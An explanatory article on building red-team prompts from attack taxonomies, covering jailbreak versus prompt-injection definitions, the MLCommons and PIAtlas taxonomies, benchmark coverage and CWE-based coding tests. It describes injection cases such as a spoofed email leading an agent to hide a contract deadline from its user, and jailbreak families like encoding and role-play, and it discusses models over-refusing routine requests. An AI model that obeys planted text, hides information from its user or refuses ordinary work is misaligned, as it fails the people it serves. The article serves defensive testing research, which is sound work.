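# Generating Red-Team Prompts from Attack Taxonomies to Test Language Models for Security Failures

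## Language models, code assistants and the security failures that red-teaming looks for

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately attacking it to learn how it fails before someone hostile does. Testers can improvise their attacks or work from an attack taxonomy, which is a structured list of software weaknesses or attack techniques with rules for classifying each case. With a taxonomy, they write test prompts for its entries, send them to the model, and count the responses that violate a security property. The systems tested range from plain chatbots to agents that edit a company's source code, and what counts as a failure depends a good deal on the type of system.

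### From predicting text to running commands

A language model is a program that continues text. It receives a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts a likely next token, appends it and repeats. Further training teaches the model to give useful answers, and one part of it, safety training, teaches the model to refuse certain requests. When the model generates text, nothing in the procedure separates instructions from data. The application's instructions, the user's question and a web page that the application fetched all arrive in one stream. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database engine, which can keep a command apart from the data it works on.

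Code assistants apply such a model to software development. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides the history of these assistants into completion tools that suggested code from the surrounding lines (2020 to 2022), chat assistants that wrote code in conversation (2022 to 2024), and agents (since 2024). All three kinds are still sold. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists GitHub Copilot for completion inside an editor, Cursor as an editor built around conversation, and Claude Code and Gemini CLI as command-line programs that developers can give a whole task.

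A coding agent is a model with tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for them. An agent asked to add a feature might read some files, edit two of them, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Each result is added to the text that the model is continuing. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, explain why tools make a successful attack more dangerous. A chatbot under attack produces text that the user can read and reject, but an agent can be made to run commands with the developer's own privileges, and a developer who has switched on automatic approval may never see them.

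### Red-teaming

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century to the simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government during the Cold War. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), the practice then moved into computer security, where a red team stages break-ins to find holes in an organisation's defences.

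Security red teams work under formal rules of engagement, specify the adversary they are imitating, and follow an agreed procedure for disclosing what they find. AI red teams have adopted less of this structure. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional ones. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the engagement, or any scanning or vulnerability analysis, and none of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues want the two communities to merge, partly because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is a model.

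The purpose of red-teaming has also shifted. It used to produce qualitative findings, which described ways to attack a system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it increasingly produces numbers, which people use to rank models and defences. One convincing example is enough to support a qualitative finding, but a number requires an agreed definition of failure, and in this field the word covers at least three different things.

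### Three kinds of security failure

A language model can answer an ordinary request with vulnerable code. Suppose a developer asks for a function that imports documents from an uploaded archive. The function handles every archive the developer tries, but a specially made archive could get it to write a file outside its own folder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this example. Its 450 programming tasks, built from 150 real vulnerabilities, describe the wanted functionality without mentioning security, and hidden tests grade the code. The six agents tested produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The strongest, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%.

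**Help for someone who asks for an attack.** In this kind of failure, the request itself is harmful. For example, a person asks for a program that will secretly record what a flatmate types, and the model writes it. The form of the request seems to matter. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) cite their own unpublished work on thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all requests to explain a harmful technique, but their refusal rates for matched requests for the working program differed by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

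A language model may follow instructions planted in the text it is given to process. In an example from David C, a recruiter's software uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant such instructions in emails, files and web pages. All 13 models followed planted instructions at least some of the time. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

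These cases differ in who is at fault and who is harmed. Nobody in the archive conversation is hostile. The developer left the security decisions to the assistant, the assistant made them badly, and the harm falls on whoever later depends on the software. Existing code may also have contributed, since *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote less secure code when the code around it was insecure. In the flatmate case, the user is the wrongdoer and a third party is the victim. When an instruction is planted, the wrongdoer is absent from the conversation, and the victim is the user, or at least the user is the one whose assistant has been manipulated. That user may never find out. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message induces the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it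 out of the summary. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer hid it from the user.

Whether a model should refuse therefore depends on the request. Refusal is the right response to the flatmate request, but it becomes a problem when a model declines something innocent that merely sounds bad. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these systems, gives the example of a user asking how to kill the Apache processes on a server, which is routine housekeeping. Refusing to write the document importer achieves nothing, since the developer still needs one. An attempt that implements nothing also passes every security test, so Wu and colleagues counted only code that passed the functional tests as well. Refusing the whole job because of the planted instruction would stop the attack, but it would leave the user without a summary and let anyone able to send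 an email switch the assistant off. The right response is to carry on with the user's task and ignore the planted text.

So a "security score" or "refusal rate" means little unless the reader knows which failure it measures. Young and Moody complain that the literature on code security routinely mixes the first two. When they screened papers for their own review, all their disagreements at the full-text stage were about whether a set of prompts tested refusal of malicious requests or avoidance of vulnerable output.

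To tell which security failure occurred, a tester has to know the model's input as well as its output. A backdoor in a program might be there because a user asked for one, or because the agent followed an instruction in a repository file to insert it.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are often confused. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety training teaches it to refuse. Prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of the application or the user. Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In a 2024 post in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), Willison says an attack counts as prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text.

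Injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the overriding text, and indirect when the text is in something the agent will read. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that in jailbreaking the adversary is typically the user, which helps distinguish a jailbreak from an indirect injection but not from a direct one.

A shop might give its customer-service bot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the customer's message, and tell it to keep those instructions confidential. If a customer gets the bot to reveal them, the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak. But the model's safety training doesn't particularly discourage reciting a shop's returns policy, and the only rule broken is the shop's. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, therefore class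 the extraction of a confidential system prompt as prompt injection. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by how it works, and the two categories overlap without either containing the other.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) instead defines injection as the step that gets the attacker's text in front of the model, and jailbreaking as the step that frees the model from its constraints, including those that only the system prompt imposes. By that definition, the customer has jailbroken the bot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classified jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its January 2024 taxonomy. Willison called this a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*.

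The definition by mechanism seems more useful for testing because it specifies what to check. If the shop in the example had never asked for confidentiality, the bot's answer to the customer would not have overridden any instruction, and it would be hard to call it a security failure of any kind. The definition also covers cases that are both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, as Willison notes, so a user who gets past those rules may have jailbroken the model through an injection.

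Distinguishing jailbreaks from prompt injection matters in practice because a filter trained on jailbreaks learns to detect requests for forbidden material, while a planted instruction may ask for something as ordinary as forwarding an email, which is objectionable only because of who is asking. A set of test prompts containing only jailbreaks has the same gap. The two problems may also differ in how fully they can be fixed. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an outsider can persuade them to misuse their privileges, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

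### Threat model, success check and attack success rate

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they know, what they control and how many attempts they get. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition with an explicit threat model, in which the attacker controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email or a file, could read the conversation up to that point, and knew the exact action the agent had to take. The agent had a single turn to respond. Real attackers seldom know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within one turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. Damianakis and Psounis assume a less informed attacker, who knows roughly what sort of system prompt is in use but not its wording. Both threat models concern prompt injection, but a model could look much safer under one than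 under the other.

A success check is the procedure for deciding whether a response is a security failure. It may be human review, a keyword search, a test that runs the generated code, or a judge, which is a language model that evaluates the response. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the check from the criterion, which is what the tester means by failure, perhaps what an expert would decide after reading the policy carefully. The check is a practical but often poor approximation of that criterion.

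The attack success rate is the share of test goals that the success check counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. An attacker who fails nineteen times and succeeds on the twentieth has achieved 100% of their goals but succeeded in only 5% of attempts. Publications use both kinds of figure. The competition's own rates are per attempt. Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3.2%, succeeded. But they could watch the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate per submission was therefore about 12.8%. Both rates are correct, but a reader who saw them in separate papers might think they described different models.

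### Why testers want a taxonomy

A success rate also depends on which attacks were tried, and in free-form testing the testers decide that. Dziemian and colleagues let participants choose freely among scenarios and models, and report that effort was uneven and that a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. This works for discovering attacks, but a scenario with few successes may be robust or may not have interested the best attackers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* describes a similar drift across the field, towards risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have been in the news.

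Testers cannot try every possible attack. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible injected texts just fifty tokens long at around 10^250, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Starting from known attacks and varying them slightly does not help much either, because the variations tend to stay close to the originals. Damianakis and Psounis argue that the problem is still manageable because working attacks follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies. If so, a tester can sample from each strategy instead of from the whole space.

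A taxonomy gives testers a list to sample from. It may catalogue attack strategies, software flaws (as MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration does) or the techniques of human intruders (as MITRE's ATT&CK does). Testers can also see which entries have no prompts against them, whereas freehand testing gives them no list to check for gaps. For example, Young and Moody merged the category lists of thirteen published collections of malicious-coding prompts into one list of 22 categories, which revealed thin coverage of attacks on firmware, hardware, embedded devices and the software supply chain.

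The list doesn't help testers notice attacks that fit none of its entries, and attackers may not favour the same entries as testers. Damianakis and Psounis labelled the submissions to LLMail-Inject, an earlier public contest in which attackers could adapt as they went, and found that contestants favoured mechanisms that curated test sets underrepresent. Free-form attacking therefore remains useful to people who work from taxonomies, because it can reveal entries they have missed.

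## What an attack taxonomy must be like before prompts can be generated from it

Most of the catalogues testers use were originally written as references for other people, such as programmers who track bugs or analysts who describe break-ins. Some are much easier to turn into test prompts than others.

### The catalogues in use

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, lists the kinds of mistake that make software or hardware insecure. The document importer from the previous section contains the mistake listed as CWE-22, path traversal, because a specially made archive could make it write outside its own folder. CWE entries come at several levels of detail, from very broad kinds of error to mistakes that occur only in particular programming languages, and an entry can have more than one parent. A tester who wants to count categories has to pick a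 level first.

MITRE's other well-known catalogue, ATT&CK, describes what intruders do. Its tactics are an intruder's immediate aims, such as getting credentials, and its techniques are ways of achieving them. ATT&CK lists keylogging, such as secretly recording a flatmate's typing, under two tactics, credential access and collection, because an intruder may want passwords or anything else the victim types. MITRE revises both catalogues regularly, so anyone who builds a test set from either needs to state which release they used.

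Three more catalogues cover attacks on AI systems themselves. MITRE ATLAS copies the layout of ATT&CK and adds case studies, including a 2024 demonstration that planted text could extract private data through Slack's AI assistant. Damianakis and Psounis cite its August 2026 release. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security, has a top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models (current edition August 2026) and another for agents (December 2025). Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of the language-model list since 2023. The adversarial machine learning taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current edition came out in March 2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities.

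A CWE entry specifies a flaw that the model's code might contain, and an ATT&CK entry specifies something a malicious user might want help with. Neither specifies how to word the prompt, which matters most when testing whether a model can be tricked. ATLAS, OWASP and NIST cover tricks of wording, but they mix them with other things.

### Harm, goal, delivery and construction

In one competition scenario, a spoofed marketing email gets an assistant to hide a contract deadline from its user. A taxonomy could classify this attack in at least four ways. The harm is whatever the user loses by missing the deadline. The attacker's goal is to have the assistant mark a message as read and leave it out of the summary. Delivery is how the text reached the model, here by email. Construction is how the attacker built the text, which might be a bare order, an order with a plausible reason, or text formatted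 to look like a notice from the email system.

An attacker can change any one of these and leave most of the others alone. The same words could arrive on a web page, for example, and the same goal, applied to a newsletter, would harm nobody. Many taxonomies use several of these axes at once, which makes attacks hard to place. Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and found that only 779 described construction, while the other 709 lay on other axes.

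The jailbreak categories in *JailBound* (2026) show how this happens. "Scenario nesting", wrapping a request in a fictional or educational setting, is about construction. "Code injection", placing instructions in code blocks or simulated tool outputs, is mostly about where the text sits. "Input fragmentation" includes splitting a request across encodings, which is construction, and across turns of a conversation, which Damianakis and Psounis would call delivery. A fictional scenario placed inside a simulated tool output fits the first two categories equally well.

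A fifth axis is how the attacker found the text. Someone may have written it in one go, or a program may have tried thousands of variants against the target. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published jailbreaks into runnable code, gives each attack one label for its search method and another for how the prompt packages the request. This seems a good way to keep more than one axis, because a reader can then check whether attacks that use search succeed more often without confusing the effect of search with that of packaging.

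### What a prompt generator needs

A taxonomy's categories need to divide attacks along one axis, with boundaries clear enough that two people would put the same prompt in the same category. Suppose a tester writes fifty prompts per category and reports a success rate for each. If one category is "data leakage" and another is "role-play", a role-play prompt that extracts data belongs to both. The tester must either count it twice or choose a category arbitrarily, and a second tester may choose differently. The categories must also be concrete enough to turn into tests. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) gives "indirect reasoning abuse" as an example of an entry that is too abstract.

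By this standard, the risk lists from OWASP and NIST are too coarse, though they work well for their intended purpose of helping organisations track and communicate about risks. Maple and colleagues point out that a single risk label can cover encoded requests, role-play and rearranged instructions. If a model fails tests under such a label, its developers learn that something went wrong but not which defence to repair.

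Maple and colleagues set out six requirements for a taxonomy that is to drive a jailbreak benchmark:

- It covers only single prompts, leaving out poisoned training data and break-ins to the surrounding infrastructure.
- Its top level sorts attacks by mechanism, meaning how the prompt manipulates the model.
- Every prompt belongs to exactly one of the lowest-level entries, which they call leaves.
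- Each split in the hierarchy uses one criterion.
- Every entry corresponds to prompts that someone can actually run.
- The entries span the major families of attack.

They add that categories must stay stable. A new attack may require a new leaf, but it should not require reclassifying old prompts, because that alone could change a model's score.

When Maple and colleagues scored eight earlier frameworks against these requirements, none met more than three, while their own met all six. They wrote the requirements for the benchmark they were planning, which makes this result less impressive. For example, a taxonomy that deliberately includes multi-turn attacks fails the first requirement. The requirements for a single axis, clear boundaries and runnable entries seem to apply more generally, though the right axis depends on the failure being tested. Someone testing for vulnerable code would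 want to sort by software weakness, because the requests are ordinary and the construction of the prompt hardly matters.

A test can also combine two lists, one of hazards and one of jailbreak techniques. In the MLCommons pipeline, a seed prompt has a label for its hazard, the kind of harm an answer might do, and keeps that label when a jailbreak technique transforms the prompt. Testers can then break down the results by hazard or by technique.

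### The MLCommons taxonomy: one attack, one place

The taxonomy that Maple and colleagues describe is version 0.7 of the jailbreak work by MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and dates from February 2026. MLCommons (2026) announced it as groundwork, not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues explain that they did not yet know how reliable their automated judges were on each type of attack, so publishing model scores could have been misleading.

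The taxonomy in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) covers only attacks by an ordinary user who sends one prompt and has no access to the model's internals. It excludes conversations over several turns and instructions planted in documents or tool outputs. It has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms.

The first family, perturbation, changes the spelling or wording of a request while keeping its meaning. Encoding abuse puts the request into another representation, such as unusual characters or a structured data format. Overt carriers openly tell the model to ignore its rules, or give it a role in which the rules supposedly don't apply. Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt are combined and ordered, for example by placing harmless context before the real request.

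To build the hierarchy, Maple and colleagues first collected real attacks from the literature of 2015 to 2025 and from public code repositories. Then they drafted a tree from existing taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge, and tried to place each collected attack in it. When an attack fitted two branches or none, they first tried tightening a definition, and split or merged branches only if that did not work. After each change they placed the whole collection again. They stopped when a full round required no structural changes, every leaf had at least one real attack, and every attack had exactly one leaf, without using a catch-all category.

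Maple and colleagues classify a prompt that uses several techniques by its dominant one. If no technique clearly dominates, they leave the prompt out of the taxonomy and reserve such cases for a future extension.

The taxonomy also departs slightly from the single axis that its requirements suggest. It divides the perturbation family into plain perturbations, which an attacker edits by hand for one prompt, and transfer perturbations, which come from automated rewriting or sustained probing and work on many prompts. Both include paraphrases, so a paraphrase that someone typed and an identical one that a program found would belong in different categories, although Maple and colleagues want placement to depend only on what an annotator can observe in the prompt. Damianakis and Psounis likewise mark the MLCommons scheme as mixing in search method. This may not matter much for a benchmark, because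 the people generating the prompts know how they made them, but it would matter to anyone labelling prompts of unknown origin.

### PIAtlas: six parts of a text, any number of labels

PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, covers direct and indirect prompt injection in chatbots and agents. They started by asking what else in the text an attacker can change to make the model comply if the attacker's request stays fixed, rather than by collecting attacks.

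Their answer comes from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction it finds in its input. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it against others, weighs any reasons for complying, judges the request within some situation, and chooses the form of its response. Each of these six decisions depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class:

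- Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself, for example by adding emphasis or cancelling earlier instructions. A plain command also counts.
- Structural spoofing changes the apparent source, by imitating the format of trusted messages.
- Obfuscation changes how legible the text is, through encoding, translation or rewording.
- Social engineering supplies a reason to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority.
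- Scenario framing replaces the situation, perhaps with a game or a fictional world.
- Output coercion constrains the response, for instance by dictating its format.

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class divides by a single criterion, such as principle of persuasion for social engineering.

Annotators label stretches of text within an attack, so one attack can belong to several classes. Short rules decide borderline cases. A claim of authority is structural spoofing if it relies on imitation formatting and social engineering if it is written in ordinary prose. A role given to the model is scenario framing, but a role that the human writer claims is social engineering. Annotators decode any hidden text first because they need to read the instruction before applying the other tests, and they consider instruction manipulation last.

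Damianakis and Psounis treat their six classes as open to revision. They would add a class for attacks that work through a part of the text no existing class covers, cannot be treated as a technique of an existing class, have appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and need a different kind of defence. They would merge two classes if models turned out to read the parts of the text those classes cover in a single decision, or if every technique of one class could be expressed in the other without changing how it works. So far, none of the 1,488 categories from earlier schemes has required a seventh class.

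Some of these criteria are much easier to apply than others. Anyone can count public sources, but it is harder to say what would show that a model reads two parts of a text in one decision, because the six decisions describe behaviour and do not correspond to known components inside a model. Damianakis and Psounis themselves say that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, though it would lose the distinction between a reason and a situation.

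### How reliable the PIAtlas labels are

A taxonomy with clear definitions can still be hard to apply. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label 8,663 attack templates (attacks with their specific requests removed). The model had to quote the words that justified each label, and over 99.5% of the quotations appeared verbatim in the template.

One of the two researchers then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels or knowing where each template came from. The agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, measured by micro-F1. This score pools the labels from all the templates and compares those that both labellers assigned with those that only one of them did:

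$$\text{micro-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared}}{2 \times \text{shared} + \text{only model} + \text{only human}}$$

If each labeller assigns 100 labels and 97 of them match, the score is 194/200, or 0.97. Repeated runs of the model on 64 templates had agreement scores of 0.99 for classes and 0.97 for techniques.

Pooling the classes somewhat inflates these high figures. Instruction manipulation appears in almost every template and accounts for about half of all the class labels in the benchmark data. Two labellers who always agree on it can score well even if they disagree on some of the harder classes, so agreement on a rare class could be noticeably lower than 0.97. The human labeller had also helped design the taxonomy. As Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge, a single annotator can't show whether two outsiders would agree with each other, which a tester adopting the scheme would most want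 to know.

They also ran a check that formed groups without using the labels. They converted 4,663 templates into lists of numbers with a text-encoding model instructed to represent how each prompt was built, not what it asked for. An algorithm then sorted the results into 33 clusters. Agreement between the clusters and the technique labels was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by the benchmark they came from gave 0.40.

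This suggests that construction leaves a detectable trace in the text, but it is weaker evidence that the categories hold across sources. Templates from different benchmarks with identical technique labels shared a cluster in only 0.3% of pairs, against 15% for random pairs, so each benchmark's wording still had a strong influence. One benchmark's version of a technique therefore probably does not represent other benchmarks' versions.

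### What common benchmarks leave out

Applying one set of labels to many benchmarks makes their contents comparable. The table shows the percentage of templates labelled with each class in four agent benchmarks (Agent Security Bench, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn), in all thirteen labelled benchmarks combined, and in a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, the contest in which attackers could adapt to the defences.

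| Class | Agent Security Bench | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | All 13 benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Structural spoofing | 40 | 20 | 94 | 82 | 35 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 69 |
| Social engineering | 0 | 0 | 89 | 64 | 29 | 67 |
| Scenario framing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Output coercion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

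The four agent benchmarks contain no scenario framing and almost no output coercion. The obfuscation in AgentDojo and AgentDyn comes from four templates. Developers often evaluate defences on these benchmarks, so a defence that passes has usually been tested against two to four of the six classes. Only two of the sources that Damianakis and Psounis examined cover all six with genuine injections, and both are small, with 154 and 20 templates.

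The biggest gap between the benchmarks and the contest is in obfuscation, at 5% in the benchmarks and 69% in the contest. Because of such gaps, Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark include some attacks from people who could adapt. The recommendation seems sensible, though the comparison rests on one contest about email assistants. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to that contest achieved their objective, so the percentages mostly show what attackers tried rather than whether obfuscation worked.

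Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen publicly disclosed real-world attacks from 2024 to 2026 and found instruction manipulation in all of them, structural spoofing in five, and obfuscation in only one (two if documented variants count). No attack fell into more than three classes. In many of them, the delivery was decisive. For example, some text was hidden from human readers in a comment that the model could still see. A taxonomy that covers only construction would classify those attacks as "plain command" and leave out what made them work. Testers who use PIAtlas for agents would benefit from varying delivery too and recording it separately.

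### One label or several

The two taxonomies differ most on attacks that combine techniques. In a hypothetical, harmless test, a document contains a planted note asking an assistant to add the answer to 7 × 8 to its summary. One version of the note is in a different language from the rest of the document. Another is in the same language but claims that the office manager needs the answer urgently. A combined version makes that claim in the other language. The assistant ignores both simple versions and obeys the combined one.

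A rule like MLCommons's would require an annotator to classify the combined note by its dominant technique. (The actual MLCommons taxonomy would exclude the note because it is a planted instruction.) If the annotator chooses the language, the report will list the failure under obfuscation, and developers may work on translated text even though translation alone did not cause a failure. If the annotator decides that neither technique dominates, the results will omit the only successful attack in the set.

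PIAtlas would give the note both labels, along with instruction manipulation, which avoids the arbitrary choice. But a table of success rates by class would then show one success for obfuscation and one for social engineering, and a reader could easily mistake them for two separate attacks. The class rates would also no longer add up to a total, and readers couldn't tell from them that the assistant failed only when the techniques were combined. To show that, the tester has to report results for combinations and also test each technique separately.

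*JailBound* has a category for hybrid attacks. This keeps one label per attack and loses no data, but the prompts in this category may have nothing in common except being mixtures, and the category overlaps with all the others by design.

How much this matters depends on how common combinations are. Damianakis and Psounis report that 38.3% of benchmark templates carry a single class. Counting the rest as combinations would overstate how common they are, because instruction manipulation is nearly universal and a template with one real trick usually counts as having two classes. Without that class, the figures in the table above give about 0.9 classes per benchmark template and 2.3 per contest template. A single label would therefore describe many benchmark attacks adequately but lose much of the information about what the contestants wrote.

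People who attack models in conversation also seem to mix techniques. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 students attack an Italian language model over several turns and collected 1,364 conversations. They sorted the techniques into seven families by mechanism but designed their annotation to capture combinations, and they note that attackers often combine role-play with related techniques.

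Single labels suit generated prompts better than collected ones. A tester who applies one transformation to a plain request knows which category the result belongs to, without having to judge which technique dominates, and can compare it with the original request. For attacks that somebody else wrote, several labels describe the text more accurately. A test set could reasonably start with single techniques and then add deliberate combinations of those that seem to interact. Damianakis and Psounis found that only a few pairs of classes occur together often, so the number of combinations worth trying may be manageable.

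### Coverage

Once a taxonomy's categories are fixed, a tester can report coverage in two senses. Coverage by testing is the share of categories for which the tester ran at least one prompt. Coverage by failure is the share of categories that produced at least one security failure. A test set can have complete coverage by testing and no coverage by failure, which is the hoped-for result with a robust model.

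Coverage by failure differs from the attack success rate. Suppose two methods each try the arithmetic test in ten scenarios, such as summarising a report or sorting an inbox. Both try every category in a six-category taxonomy.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the assistant obeyed the planted note | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Categories tried | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Categories that produced at least one failure | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

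Method A has the higher success rate, at 80% against 50% for Method B, but all eight of its successes come from one category, perhaps structural spoofing. A developer who fixed that weakness could reduce Method A's success rate to zero. Method B exposes four weaknesses, three of which Method A failed to exploit. The first row is more useful for estimating how likely an attacker is to succeed, and the last row for deciding what to repair.

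Coverage figures are easy to inflate. One prompt is enough to count a category as tested, and if attacks can have several labels, one prompt can count towards three or four categories without testing any of them alone. Damianakis and Psounis address the first problem by counting a class as covered only if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates are labelled with it. That means at least 100 templates in a benchmark of 2,000, but only one in a benchmark of 20.

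Coverage by testing also depends on the level of the hierarchy at which it is measured. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* implements twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories, so its coverage is 100% at that level. Since each attack belongs to exactly one mechanism, the twelve can cover at most twelve of the seventeen mechanisms, or 71%. The paper then excluded one attack from its analysis because the automated judge could not assess it properly. That attack was the only one in its category, so the results cover seven categories and at most eleven mechanisms.

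## Turning catalogued software weaknesses into coding requests

CWE entries describe mistakes in code, so a tester who starts from an entry has to think of a task in which a programmer might make that mistake. The resulting prompt can be an ordinary developer request, with no trick wording or bad intent.

### From a database weakness to a test prompt

CWE-89 is SQL injection, the older attack that prompt injection is named after. It covers programs that build a database command by pasting in text from outside. For example, a company's staff page might have a search box for finding a user by name, and the program behind it might put whatever somebody types into the middle of a command. This works for Smith, but when somebody types O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and the remaining letters as part of the command. Usually that only causes an error, but a person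 who chooses the text carefully can make the database run their own command.

To test for this weakness, the tester asks the model for a Python function that takes a name and returns the matching user from the database. The function can paste the name into the database command, or it can send the command with a placeholder and pass the name separately, so that the database treats the name as data whatever characters it contains. Both versions find the right user for an ordinary name like Smith, and both would probably pass the developer's own tests. Only the placeholder version ensures that no name can change what the command does, which is what the tester is checking.

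The prompt doesn't have to be hostile, because it tests whether the model chooses a secure method when the choice is left to it. Hostile wording would make the result harder to interpret. For example, if the request told the model to paste a name into a command, a vulnerable answer might show only that the model follows instructions.

A good request allows both a safe and an unsafe solution that do the same job. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) uses CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks. Each task comes with two reference solutions, one that passes only the functional tests and one that also passes the security test. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cryptography tasks, accepts a task only if someone could introduce a flaw without changing the code's purpose.

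Some CWE entries are hard to test this way. A single function may not show whether an application is missing an authorisation check, for instance, because the check could be elsewhere. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) generated Python tasks from programming areas that cover 18 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous ones. Its analysers never reported missing authorisation, probably because generic rules can't detect it in a standalone script. When a test finds no failures in a category, it may be because the test can't detect them.

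### The Copilot scenarios and their descendants

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) were the first to turn catalogued weaknesses into coding requests systematically. They took MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, set aside seven that their set-up could not examine, and created three scenarios for each of the other 18. Each scenario was a short, unfinished Python or C program, and an obvious way of completing it could introduce the weakness. They drew some scenarios from MITRE's examples and from the documentation for CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for insecure patterns, and devised the rest themselves.

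GitHub Copilot, then in technical preview, offered up to 25 completions for each scenario. Pearce and colleagues checked each finished program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, using CodeQL where possible and reading the code otherwise. Of 1,084 valid programs, 477 (44%) were vulnerable. The rate ranged from 19% for cross-site scripting (putting a visitor's text into a web page without making it harmless) to 88% for null pointer dereference (here, mostly using a block of memory without checking that the program had been given one). The three SQL injection scenarios produced 33 vulnerable programs out of 57. Further experiments with reworded prompts and hardware designs brought the totals to 89 scenarios and 1,689 programs, about 40% of them vulnerable. Later papers usually cite the 40% figure. Pearce and colleagues did not check whether the programs worked, so a program that did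 the wrong thing still counted as safe if it lacked the targeted weakness.

The 40% figure comes from one early product and one set of scenarios. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated the exercise with 29 scenarios and a later version of Copilot. The rate was around 27%, according to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026). Some of the drop may be due to the smaller set of scenarios.

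Unfinished programs work as prompts for a completion tool, but people usually ask a chat assistant for code in ordinary language. In *LLMSecEval*, Tony, Mutas and colleagues (2023) converted the Copilot material into 150 written requests. They took the three best-ranked working programs from each scenario, 162 in all, and had OpenAI's Codex model describe each one in English. Two researchers then discarded the unusable descriptions and edited the rest, removing warnings about vulnerabilities and terms tied to one programming language. Each request comes with a secure Python solution for comparison.

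Other researchers still use these requests. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) sent 81 of them to seven tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, which were already old when the results came out. At least 73% of the resulting code was vulnerable.

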